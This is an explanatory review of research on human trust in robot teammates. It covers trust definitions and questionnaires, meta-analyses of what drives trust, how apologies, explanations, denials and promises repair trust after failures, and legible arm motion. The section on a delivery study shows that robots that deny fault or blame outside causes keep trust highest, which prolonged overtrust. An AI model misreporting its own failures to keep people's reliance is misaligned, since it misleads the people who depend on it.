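# Trust in human-robot teams: what makes a robot's actions trusted and how robots adapt to their teammates

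## What trust in a robot teammate means and how it is measured

Human-robot teams are groups in which people share a task with robots that choose at least some of their own actions. Search and rescue is a common example, since a robot can enter places that would endanger a person. Suppose such a robot has to drive between two points in a town. One operator (the teammate who commands the robot and can stop it) wants it to arrive quickly and does not care how close it comes to obstacles. Another wants it to drive slowly and stay well clear of them. If the robot drives fast and close to obstacles, the first operator will trust it more afterwards and the second will trust it less. *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2014) gives this example as a reason why engineers cannot simply program trustworthy behaviour into a robot beforehand, and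 it goes on to simulate both kinds of operator.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in machines began with industrial automation. In 1975, Thomas Sheridan proposed that trust affects how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other, and others then studied it in process plants, cockpits and ships. Lee and See brought that work together in *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The other standard definition comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control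 that party.

One definition treats trust as an attitude, and the other treats it as a readiness to act. *Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, combines them by describing the intention to trust as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. An operator whose opinion of a robot stays the same may let it cross an empty car park alone but take the controls outside a school. Willingness is the more useful notion for teams because it changes with the perceived risk, so trust here means a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something could go wrong.

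Trust is distinct from trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness and reliance. Trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves to be depended on. Perceived trustworthiness is how far a teammate thinks it does. Reliance is what the person does, such as letting the robot carry on or following its advice. If the cautious operator sees the robot scrape a wall, she judges it less trustworthy (perceived trustworthiness), becomes less willing to leave it alone (trust), and stops it (withdrawing her reliance). Stopping the robot is an intervention, as is overruling it or doing its job for it. Each of these steps can fail to happen. She may never see the scrape, or she may see it and have no time to act.

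Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do in the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as the diagonal on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust lies above the line. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when their automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below the line, and their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Trust should also vary with the robot's different functions and with changing conditions. If a robot drives well but maps badly, an operator who trusts it equally at both will misjudge one of them. An operator will also misjudge the robot if their trust stays the same after fog has blocked its sensors.

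The town drive exposes an assumption in that graph, which is that the robot's capability is the same for every operator. Capability depends on what the robot is supposed to achieve, and the two operators want different things. Both could judge its driving with perfect accuracy and still trust it to very different degrees. A robot therefore has no single level of trustworthiness, at least when its teammates disagree about what a good job is.

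### What people judge when they judge a robot

Mayer and colleagues found three characteristics recurring in the earlier literature on why one person trusts another. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person for reasons other than profit. They treat the three as separable, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. They also argue that predictability is not enough for trust, because a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any.

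For automation, Lee and See put performance, process and purpose in the place of these three.

| Between people (Mayer and colleagues) | In automation (Lee and See) | What an operator might ask about the driving robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the machine does and how reliably | Does it get there without hitting anything? |
| Integrity | Process: whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the user | Does it choose its routes in a way I can follow and accept? |
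| Benevolence | Purpose: whether people are using it as its designers intended | Did they build it for jobs like mine, with my interests in view? |

The middle column replaces integrity and benevolence, the moral terms in the left column, with process and purpose, which are mostly engineering terms. Researchers still disagree about whether losing the moral meaning matters.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman think trust in a robot can involve morality as well as performance. The *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires, gives their 2021 definition of trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects the other's future action to show some mix of performance (ability, reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity, benevolence). On the narrower view, only performance makes sense for a machine.

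A philosophical argument and some data support the narrower view. Automation has no intentions of its own, as Lee and See point out, and loyalty or goodwill is hard to make sense of without them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, separated three accounts of trust. The rational account is only a prediction that the other party will deliver, the affective account needs goodwill, and the normative account needs a party who can answer for what it does. AI meets only the rational account, which Ryan argued describes reliance rather than trust. He also warned that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Floyd and colleagues note that, of all the factors earlier studies had linked to trust in robots, those related to the robot's performance were the strongest indicators. And when people rate simple robots on moral words, many decline to answer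 because the word does not fit.

People's ratings of robots support the wider view of trust, which includes moral trust as well as trust in performance. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle divided 798 participants among 32 conditions, which combined four scenarios, four qualities (reliable, capable, ethical, sincere), and a change for the better or the worse. Ratings changed on all four qualities, but the pattern best fitted two dimensions, performance trust (reliable and capable) and moral trust (ethical and sincere). The two also seem to change separately in live interaction. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003) after a small humanoid robot, secretly controlled by a person, violated its users' trust, but the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). In *Tactile interaction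 with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), participants initially rated the robot as more reliable than ethical, transparent or benevolent, and moral trust rose over the session, though not significantly in every condition.

The 798-person study is by far the strongest of these. The 2023 experiment kept only 14 of its 24 participants after technical faults, and p-values of 0.07 and 0.003 do not establish that the two kinds of trust behaved differently. Severity is also a confound, since a moral lapse may reduce trust more simply because it is a bigger lapse. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a search-and-rescue experiment designed so that the two failures have equal magnitude.

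Ryan asks whether a machine can merit trust, while the psychologists ask what people feel towards it, so both can be right. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* argues that people come to trust a social robot much as they trust each other, though it cannot deserve that trust, and calls this "trust without trustworthiness". Donati argued in 2025 against dismissing trust in autonomous agents as misplaced, but also against applying the full human notion of trust to them. For a team, the psychological question is the pressing one, since a teammate who feels deceived may switch the robot off whatever philosophers conclude. The evidence on that question favours two dimensions of trust over one, but it does not yet show how much the moral dimension helps predict who will rely on the robot.

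The robot gave the cautious operator's priorities too little weight. Her complaint fits neither dimension neatly, because the robot had the skill to keep its distance and did not lie. The closest description is a lack of benevolence, in the sense of motives that match one's own.

### Questionnaires

Bonnie Muir's short questionnaire from the late 1980s is the oldest of the three that recur in robot studies. People rate how predictable and dependable the machine is, how much faith they have that it will cope in future, and how much they trust it overall. Muir had expected trust to grow in that order, from predictability to faith. Lee and See report that in her later work with Neville Moray, faith came first and predictability last, apparently because operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it run. Separate ratings can therefore show differences that a single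 trust score would hide. But Muir's questions come from process control, where a machine's honesty is not a concern, and they do not cover the moral side of trust.

Kristin Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale (2016) for robots. In its 14-item short version, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for instance, act consistently or malfunction. Most of the items concern how well the robot functions, so this scale also leans towards performance. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) warn that self-report in general is affected by people picturing robots differently, interpreting the same word differently and finding some questions ambiguous. They suggest briefing people beforehand and defining the terms, which would help with the wording but probably less with people's different images of robots.

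The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) grew out of the wider view of trust. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe its development in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. They began with 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness and asked people to place each between "capacity trust" and "personal trust". They expected two clusters but found four: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. The first version, released with instructions in *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), has four items per cluster, each rated from 0 to 7 or marked "Does Not Fit". For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into unlabelled groups, choosing how many to use, from two to six. Three quarters used four or more, and the groupings supported a fifth dimension, benevolence, which brought the questionnaire to 20 items.

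The MDMT is the most carefully built of the three on the moral side, but people may not use all five dimensions when they judge a particular robot. Correlations between the subscales are often above 0.5, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. Malle and Ullman concede that people may distinguish more kinds of trust in concept than they do in their judgements, but they cite a study in Ullman's dissertation in which learning about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the others. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists tests of factor structure and reliability for the first version but no test of validity, which would check whether the scores track anything outside the questionnaire. The database's entry for the second version gives it only 23% on a checklist of good practice. Malle and Ullman reasonably point out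 that the field has few agreed standards to validate against.

The "Does Not Fit" box keeps meaningless ratings out of the average, because someone who finds it absurd to call a wheeled robot "principled" doesn't have to pick a number. But it also means that the moral average only includes people who already see the robot as something like a person.

All three questionnaires measure trust at a single point, usually before or after the task. If trust collapses halfway through and recovers by the end, the final score won't show the drop. Researchers therefore repeat the ratings during the task. Malle and Ullman recommend a ten-item short form for this, because people who see the same 20 items repeatedly start answering without thinking. Repeated ratings show when trust changed, which often suggests why. But each rating interrupts the work and draws the person's attention to their trust in the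 robot. Webb and Hunt leave pop-up surveys out of their scheme because, they argue, nobody would welcome them on a dangerous mission.

### Behaviour, and how it parts from stated trust

Researchers can instead observe behavior by counting interventions, timing decisions, and recording how often someone hands the robot a job. This takes none of the teammate's attention and can continue for a whole mission. But it measures reliance, which is only partly driven by trust. According to Lee and See, reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in her own skill. People who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control.

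Counting how often operators intervene can misrepresent how much they trust a robot. A cautious operator with three robots to watch and a deadline may let one run because she is too busy to stop it, even though she would rate it low. A hurried operator may rate the same robot highly but stop it in mid-street because headquarters has changed the destination. The count would wrongly suggest that the hurried operator trusts the robot less. Floyd and colleagues, who use interruptions as their measure, recognise the problem of changed goals and assume that such cases will be rare.

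Experiments also show this gap. Lee and See describe a study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then underused the automated aids more. They also describe a simulated pasteurisation plant where participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Participants' decisions to delegate followed their trust more closely when they believed they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a human colleague. If so, reliance is a somewhat better guide to trust in robots than to trust between people.

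People can also cooperate without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A stop button similarly protects a robot's operator. She risks little with a finger on it, so letting the robot run is weaker evidence of trust than leaving the room would be.

### Three ways of working together

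What counts as reliance depends on how the team divides the work, and three arrangements recur in this research.

In the first arrangement, the robot works under a supervisor, as on the town drive. The operator gives a command, the robot carries it out, and the operator relies on it by not intervening. In another arrangement, the robot advises and a person decides. It might recommend searching a building from the north side, and the team leader relies on it by agreeing. Lee and See observe that people can watch a machine that supplies information even while they ignore it, but cannot see how a machine that acts would have done once they have switched it off. The team leader may therefore learn that rejected advice was right, but a supervisor who stops a robot gets no such evidence, which may be one reason why lost trust in machines that act is slow to return.

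In the remaining arrangement, a person and a robot act in a shared space, and neither is simply in charge from moment to moment. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres. Participants could watch the rovers search, walk near them while both avoided a collision, or call one over for a joint search. Reliance here is partly a matter of movement, and changes in people's scores on Schaefer's scale correlated with how closely their movements synchronised with those of the rover they used most. Synchrony is a promising measure for a robot that cannot stop to ask questions, but the evidence comes from one small study. Physical closeness alone is ambiguous. Some participants said that a robot that stayed nearby became part of the team, but when communications failed, a nearby robot that did not respond made their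 frustration worse. In the interviews reported in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Sobhani, Webb and colleagues, 2024), people disputed integrity more than any other element of trust.

### Putting priorities into a formula

In all three arrangements, the robot needs a definition of a good outcome. Engineers write this as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. The robot looks for the action whose outcome scores highest, which it can do without wanting anything.

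For the town drive, a simple version subtracts one point for every second and some number of points, *w*, for every close pass by an obstacle:

reward = −(seconds) − *w* × (close passes)

Suppose the fast route takes 12 seconds with three close passes, and the careful route takes 20 seconds with none. The two operators agree on these facts and differ only in *w*. For the hurried operator, *w* might be 1, so the fast route wins with a score of −15 to the careful route's −20. For the cautious operator, *w* might be 5, which lowers the fast route's score to −27 and makes the careful route better. The preference switches where *w* is about 2.7.

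Value alignment, in these studies, is the match between how the robot and the person weight conflicting goals. When the match is poor, even a highly capable robot will keep making choices its teammate considers bad, and improving its skill will not fix this. A good match is hard to achieve because people seldom know their own weights, *w*, let alone state them. When a person intervenes, the robot can infer that they disliked the drive, but not whether the problem was the time it took or the close passes.

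## How success, failure and apology change trust

The cautious operator's trust in the driving robot may rise or fall with every trip it makes. Her temperament, her past experience with machines and the pressure she works under might affect her trust as much as the robot's driving does. Until about 2010, reviews of the research compared such influences only in words. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) quantified them in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*.

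### What the pooled studies found

Hancock and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies. They collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, of which ten had usable correlations with trust and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. They sorted the possible influences on trust into those of the robot, the person and the environment, which includes the team and the task. They divided the robot's factors into performance, such as reliability and failure rate, and attributes, such as personality, closeness and resemblance to a human.

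In their results, *r* is the correlation between trust and the factor. It would be 1 if trust rose in perfect step with the factor and 0 if the two were unrelated. The experimental measure, *d*, is the difference in average trust between two groups, in standard deviations.

| Factor | *r* | Studies | *d* | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 10 | 0.71 | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
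| Robot: performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Person | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |

Performance had the strongest relationship with trust on both measures. A *d* of 0.71 means that the average person working with the better robot trusts it more than about three quarters of the people working with the worse robot trust theirs. The correlation of 0.34 is more modest, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in trust.

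Both figures are uncertain. The 0.71 comes from only two experiments, as Hancock and colleagues warn, although their results agreed closely. The 0.34 comes from five correlational studies whose results differed. Chance differences between samples explain only 3% of that variation, so the 0.34 probably averages over situations in which performance mattered to very different degrees. The evidence on personal characteristics is even weaker, since one of the two experiments found no effect and the other found a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues infer from this that researchers had barely studied personal characteristics, and they caution against concluding that such characteristics don't matter.

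Performance plausibly does matter most to trust, because someone who depends on a robot to finish a job can learn more about the risk by watching it work than from its shape or voice. But the way researchers measured trust probably also made performance look more important. Nearly all the studies relied on people's own ratings, and if a questionnaire is mostly about performance, a malfunction will affect the scores more readily than anything else.

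Hancock and colleagues updated the analysis in 2021 in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which kept the three categories and added significant factors to each, including the person. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors still outweigh human ones, but human factors such as satisfaction with the interaction now count too. Satisfaction with an interaction depends largely on what the robot did, so that example weakens the earlier ranking less than it seems to.

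*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) covered studies from January 2011 to mid-2020 and grouped them by the risk the person faced: that the robot might be incompetent, misuse personal information, lose the person money in a game, or be large and heavy enough to hurt them. Studies of the robot's competence were the most likely to show gains in trust. However, the result was significant only in the analysis that estimated each group separately, not in the one that compared the groups. This is good evidence that a robot's performance affects trust, but not that it does so more than the other risks.

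### Losses and gains within a session

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracked how trust changed from one event to the next, which an average across studies cannot show. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building, and in the other it went to count the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had scripted, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students filled in Schaefer's 14-item trust questionnaire at each stage, and their average scores out of 100 were as follows.

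| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After reading about the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, success raised trust by about 11 points and failure then lowered it by 19.5. In the counting task, failure lowered it by 20. Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The students started with a written description of a working robot, so they presumably expected it to succeed and learned less from a success than from a failure. If a robot is supposed to work nearly every time, lowering one's trust sharply after a failure may be good calibration rather than an overreaction. The happy face also came with every success, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from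 the work itself.

Sometimes the loss of trust is permanent. Hancock and colleagues describe a military robot called SWORD that was deployed to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational by then, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. A robot can't regain trust by working well if nobody uses it.

### When the failure comes

The same failure may reduce trust more at one point in a task than at another. Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and colleagues tested this in two experiments with remotely driven robots. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), the driving was hard enough that participants had to rely on the robot's autonomy. The researchers made the robot unreliable for a stretch at different points in different runs, and varied the order of the runs. The experiment had 24 participants, according to Naderi and colleagues.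 The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched the autonomy on or off, and how well they thought they had done.

In one study where a person and a robot shared the driving, participants' trust followed their own actions more closely than it followed the robot's performance. This doesn't fit well with the meta-analyses, but the shared control may explain it. When control passes back and forth, the person can't easily tell who caused a collision, and may judge the robot partly by how the whole run went.

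In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during the run instead of only at the end. Early drops in reliability lowered trust, but this did not show up in ratings taken after the run. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's reliability. When the robot displayed how confident it was, people changed how they divided the driving but not how much they trusted it, another case of reliance changing independently of trust.

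Nearly all the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled measured trust only once, afterwards, so they could miss a loss of trust caused by early failures. That loss matters in practice because an operator who distrusts a robot for the first half of a mission will spend that half watching it or doing its job, whatever level of trust she reports at the end.

Later work has not settled the question of order. Alessandra Rossi and colleagues, in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust...* (2017), showed people a storyboard of a domestic robot making small or large errors and then asked whether they would trust it in an emergency. Their main conclusion was that worse errors reduced trust more. Naderi and colleagues always put the failure after a success, so their scores can't show how a failure on first contact would have affected trust.

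### What a robot can say after a failure

Trust repair is what a robot says or does after a mistake to regain trust. Most research on it concerns apologies, explanations, denials and promises. According to Connor Esterwood's *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), an apology is supposed to work by encouraging forgiveness, and an explanation by telling the person what happened. A denial rejects responsibility, and a promise commits the robot to doing better.

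Messages meant to repair trust in a robot help little on average. Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, and compared repair messages with no repair at all. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that the effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. The individual studies suggest that messages can help in some circumstances and backfire in others, which the average does not show.

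**Apologies.** Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three robot studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. The difference may depend partly on whether the robot accepts blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot that apologised and accepted fault did better than one that denied it, across different kinds of failure. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies.

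In the brick-fetching task, trust rose by 8.6 points after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss caused by the failure. In the counting task, it recovered 38%. But Naderi and colleagues had no group in which the robot failed and did not apologize, so some of the recovery may reflect the shock wearing off. That could be a large part of it, since repair messages barely outperform silence in the meta-analysis. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Several of them said that on a noisy, hurried building site they would rather have the problem fixed than hear an apology. Their complaint is reasonable, but five people are far too few to establish a pattern.

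How well a robot's explanation repairs trust depends on the cause it gives. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot did not follow a person's directions. The robot then blamed outside circumstances, its lack of ability or its lack of integrity, or gave no reason. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it least.

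The evidence is mixed on whether denying fault helps a robot. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that denial can leave a robot worse off than saying nothing. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or a lack of integrity. Yet Bai and Chen's result suggests that people respond well when a robot places the blame elsewhere. These findings could fit together if a bare "I didn't do it" annoys people but a believable alternative cause persuades them. Presumably it also helps the robot if the person did not see what happened.

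When a robot promises to do better after a failure, its reputation depends on its next attempt. *WSM-Aware HRI* notes that breaking the promise reduces trust more sharply than failing again after a simpler repair. A promise is therefore risky for a robot that doesn't know why it failed.

*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot failed repeatedly. Compensation worked better than the other repairs. It raised trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort. Unlike an apology, compensation gives the person something, which may be why it works better when failures are repeated.

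Whether a robot's attempt to repair trust works can depend on when it is made. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, in *Timing is key for robot trust repair* (2015), put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust the robot all worked if the robot gave them when it next asked the person to follow it, but none worked straight after the mistake. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) also says that the success of these three repairs depends on timing. Perhaps an early apology has lost its effect by the time the person has to decide, while one given at the moment of decision can still influence it. In *When Robots Say No*, the robot explains itself earlier, during the violation, before the person has decided how to interpret what it is doing.

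These experiments leave gaps. Robinette and colleagues did not test denial, and a late denial might sound more like an excuse. Naderi and colleagues had their robot apologise right after it failed, but apologies made at that point had no effect in the evacuation experiment.

### Explanation and denial in a delivery task

The most detailed account of how particular messages move trust comes from Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. Participants played hospital workers in an online simulation. Before each of 60 deliveries, they chose whether to send a robot on its own or steer it themselves, and they also had a counting task that stood in for sorting medicines. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. When it failed, it gave one of four messages:

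- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as a smudged camera that a staff member had since cleaned
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial, such as that someone had given it the wrong room information

The researchers recruited 19 people and analysed data from 16 of them. They used a hidden Markov model, assuming that a person is always in one of two hidden states, high trust or low trust. The state affects the odds that the person sends the robot. The result of the delivery, and any message that follows a failure, affect the odds that the person switches state. The researchers fitted the model by finding the odds that best explained people's choices. In the high-trust state, people sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, compared with about half the time in the low-trust state.

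| What happened | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| It failed and denied fault | 88% | 0% |
| It failed and explained briefly | 83% | 0% |
| It failed and explained at length | 74% | 10% |
| It failed, apologised and promised | 67% | 4% |
| The person steered it | 14% | 0% |

Denial preserved existing trust best but did nothing for people whose trust was already low. For them, the long explanation worked best, though it was only half as effective as a successful delivery. People with low trust never regain it by steering the robot, as one would expect if taking over keeps them from seeing how the robot would have done.

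This experiment did not find the usual pattern, in which failure lowers trust more than success raises it. A success raises trust in 21% of low-trust people, while a failure followed by a short explanation lowers it in only 17% of high-trust people. However, every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have fallen without one.

The messages also differed in ways their labels don't show. The long explanations described a remedy as well as a cause, so the remedy may have helped rather than the length. The denials always blamed another culprit, and participants learned of the failure from a system administrator's report rather than seeing it themselves. These conditions are about as favourable to a denial as any could be, which probably explains much of the conflict with the studies in which denial did badly. The promises carried no risk because each delivery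 used a robot with a new name, so no participant ever saw a particular robot break its word.

With 16 people making 60 deliveries each and a quarter of the deliveries failing, there were at most about 240 failures, or roughly 60 per message. The actual number was lower because people often steered. The difference between 10% and 4% may therefore reflect only a handful of choices.

If the estimates are right and half the deliveries are complex, a robot that always denies fault would keep people in the high-trust state about 53% of the time in the long run. The figure would be 49% if it always gave the short explanation, 47% with the long one, and 41% with the apology and promise. A robot that could tell which state a person was in would also reach about 53%, without denying fault, by giving short explanations to people with high trust and long ones to people with low trust. Mangalindan and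 colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault.

However, more trust was not obviously better in this task. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering earned a guaranteed 30. Sending a robot that succeeds three times in four earns 12.5 points on average, and it would have to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. People may have sent it to save effort, which is a good reason. But anyone trying to maximise their score, as the instructions asked, was overtrusting the robot in the high-trust state, and the messages that kept trust high prolonged that mistake.

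Under the model, a participant had a 94% chance of beginning the main task with low trust. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that this may be because their participants were relatively old, with a median age of 35, or because the robot had failed during the five practice deliveries. The second explanation would resemble the effect of early failure that Desai and colleagues found, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the practice failures were not varied.

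### The second and third failure

An apology that may be enough after one failure can fall short after several. In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 participants work with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust and followed each violation with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three violations, none of the four had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up about equally effective, and denials were consistently the worst.

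In an announcement from the University of Michigan, Robert took this as support for the adage in the title and suggested that there may be a limit beyond which trust cannot fully return. *When Robots Say No* points out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover before the next violation. The experiment shows that talk does not make up for repeated failure, but it does not show whether a long run of good work would. In the delivery study, good work was the most effective repair.

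People's willingness to keep using a robot can fall faster than their trust scores. After each brick task, Naderi and colleagues asked the students whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure, 90% said yes, but after two, only 63% did. Yet the average trust score at the end of the counting task was 61.0, only about four points below their starting average. Some of those who refused said two errors in two simple tasks meant the robot wasn't reliable enough for construction work. Those who agreed said the robot deserved one more try because it had apologized and clearly admitted its mistake.

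The refusals look reasonable, because by then the robot had succeeded twice and failed twice, a poor record for a task as simple as fetching and counting foam bricks. If an apology had kept willingness at 90%, people would have been trusting the robot more than its performance justified. Naderi and colleagues propose a better response to the second failure, in which the robot shows evidence of its work, asks a person to confirm each step, or hands the task over.

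### Whether repair restores belief in ability or only goodwill

A teammate can forgive a robot and still not want to rely on it. Naderi and colleagues looked for this using the separate questions in Schaefer's scale. When the robot failed to fetch the brick, the students' rating of whether it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. Ratings of competence and consistency fell to the low 50s and rose only to the low 60s after the apology. Ratings of warmth, such as friendliness and good communication, fell less, to the mid-60s, and recovered to the high 70s. After the apology, the students liked the robot about as much as when it succeeded, but they still doubted that it could do the job. In the counting task, ratings of warmth recovered only partly.

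*Three strikes and you are out!* supports the same conclusion. No message fully restored ability or integrity, leaving benevolence as the exception among the three characteristics that Mayer and colleagues described. This makes sense for apologies, because expressing regret doesn't show whether the robot will get it right next time.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. A human or robot partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Citing an error repaired every dimension of perceived trustworthiness, while citing a choice repaired perceived ability but left benevolence and integrity damaged. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

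The kind of trust a message restores probably depends on which beliefs about the robot it gives the person reason to revise, so the studies need not conflict. "I'm sorry" suggests that the robot is on the person's side but gives no evidence of its skill. "I took the fast route on purpose" shows that the robot could have avoided the danger and chose not to. The full recovery of trust after an admitted error is harder to explain this way, since a robot that misses threats is less able than one that sees them. Participants may have already assumed something worse, or the admission may have reassured them that the robot would be honest about its other limitations.

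The effect on trust also depends on the type of failure. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, incompetence mainly lowered performance trust and lapses of integrity mainly lowered moral trust. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* found that moral violations did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. A robot that apologises in the same way for every failure will therefore often fail to address the kind of trust it has damaged.

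The cautious operator's complaint is the kind that researchers have studied least. Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed the trust repair literature and noted that no robot study had explicitly examined violations of benevolence. They gave acting against a person's wishes as a possible example. Deliberately choosing a fast, risky route comes close to such a violation, and the robot did almost exactly that on the town drive. If it told her honestly that it had passed close to the obstacles to save time, she might well conclude that it drives skilfully, which she may never have doubted. But she would have no reason to expect it to drive differently tomorrow unless it also put more weight on keeping its distance.

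## How a robot's movement, explanations and expressions affect trust

Researchers have also studied trust by having a robot do the same job in different ways. They have changed the path its arm takes, what it says about its reasoning, whether it offers help before anyone asks, and whether it nods and gestures. All of these can affect trust, but their effects are hard to separate from the robot's usefulness, because a robot that is easy to understand is usually also easier to work with.

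### Predictable and legible movement

Suppose two cups stand close together in front of a robot, and a person needs to know which one it is about to pick up. If the arm goes straight for the right-hand cup, it follows the path that anyone who already knew the choice would expect, but the start of that path looks much the same as a reach for the left-hand cup. Swinging the arm out to the right first is a movement few people would expect, but it shows early which cup the robot will pick up.

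*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People write neatly for others but scrawl in their diaries, and a friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl even if it was hard to read.

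Their formula assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. The observer therefore considers each possible goal and asks how wasteful the movement so far would be if that were the goal. If waste simply means extra distance, then for each cup:

detour = distance covered so far + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start

The probability of a goal falls exponentially as its detour grows. In this example, the cups are 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. Both are equally likely goals at first, and every 10 cm of detour makes a goal about 2.7 times less likely. When the hand is 20 cm forward, the observer's estimates are as follows.

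| Path | Hand's position | Detour if it wants the right cup | Detour if it wants the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 cm right of centre | 0 cm | 4.4 cm | 61% |
| Wide | 15 cm right of centre | 4.4 cm | 15.8 cm | 76% |

The wide path is 4.4 cm longer than necessary, but the excess would be far greater if the robot were reaching for the other cup, and this difference helps an observer tell which cup is the goal. To plan a legible movement, the robot searches for the path along which an observer would give its true goal the highest probability on average. It gives more weight to the early part, since any path makes the goal obvious by the end.

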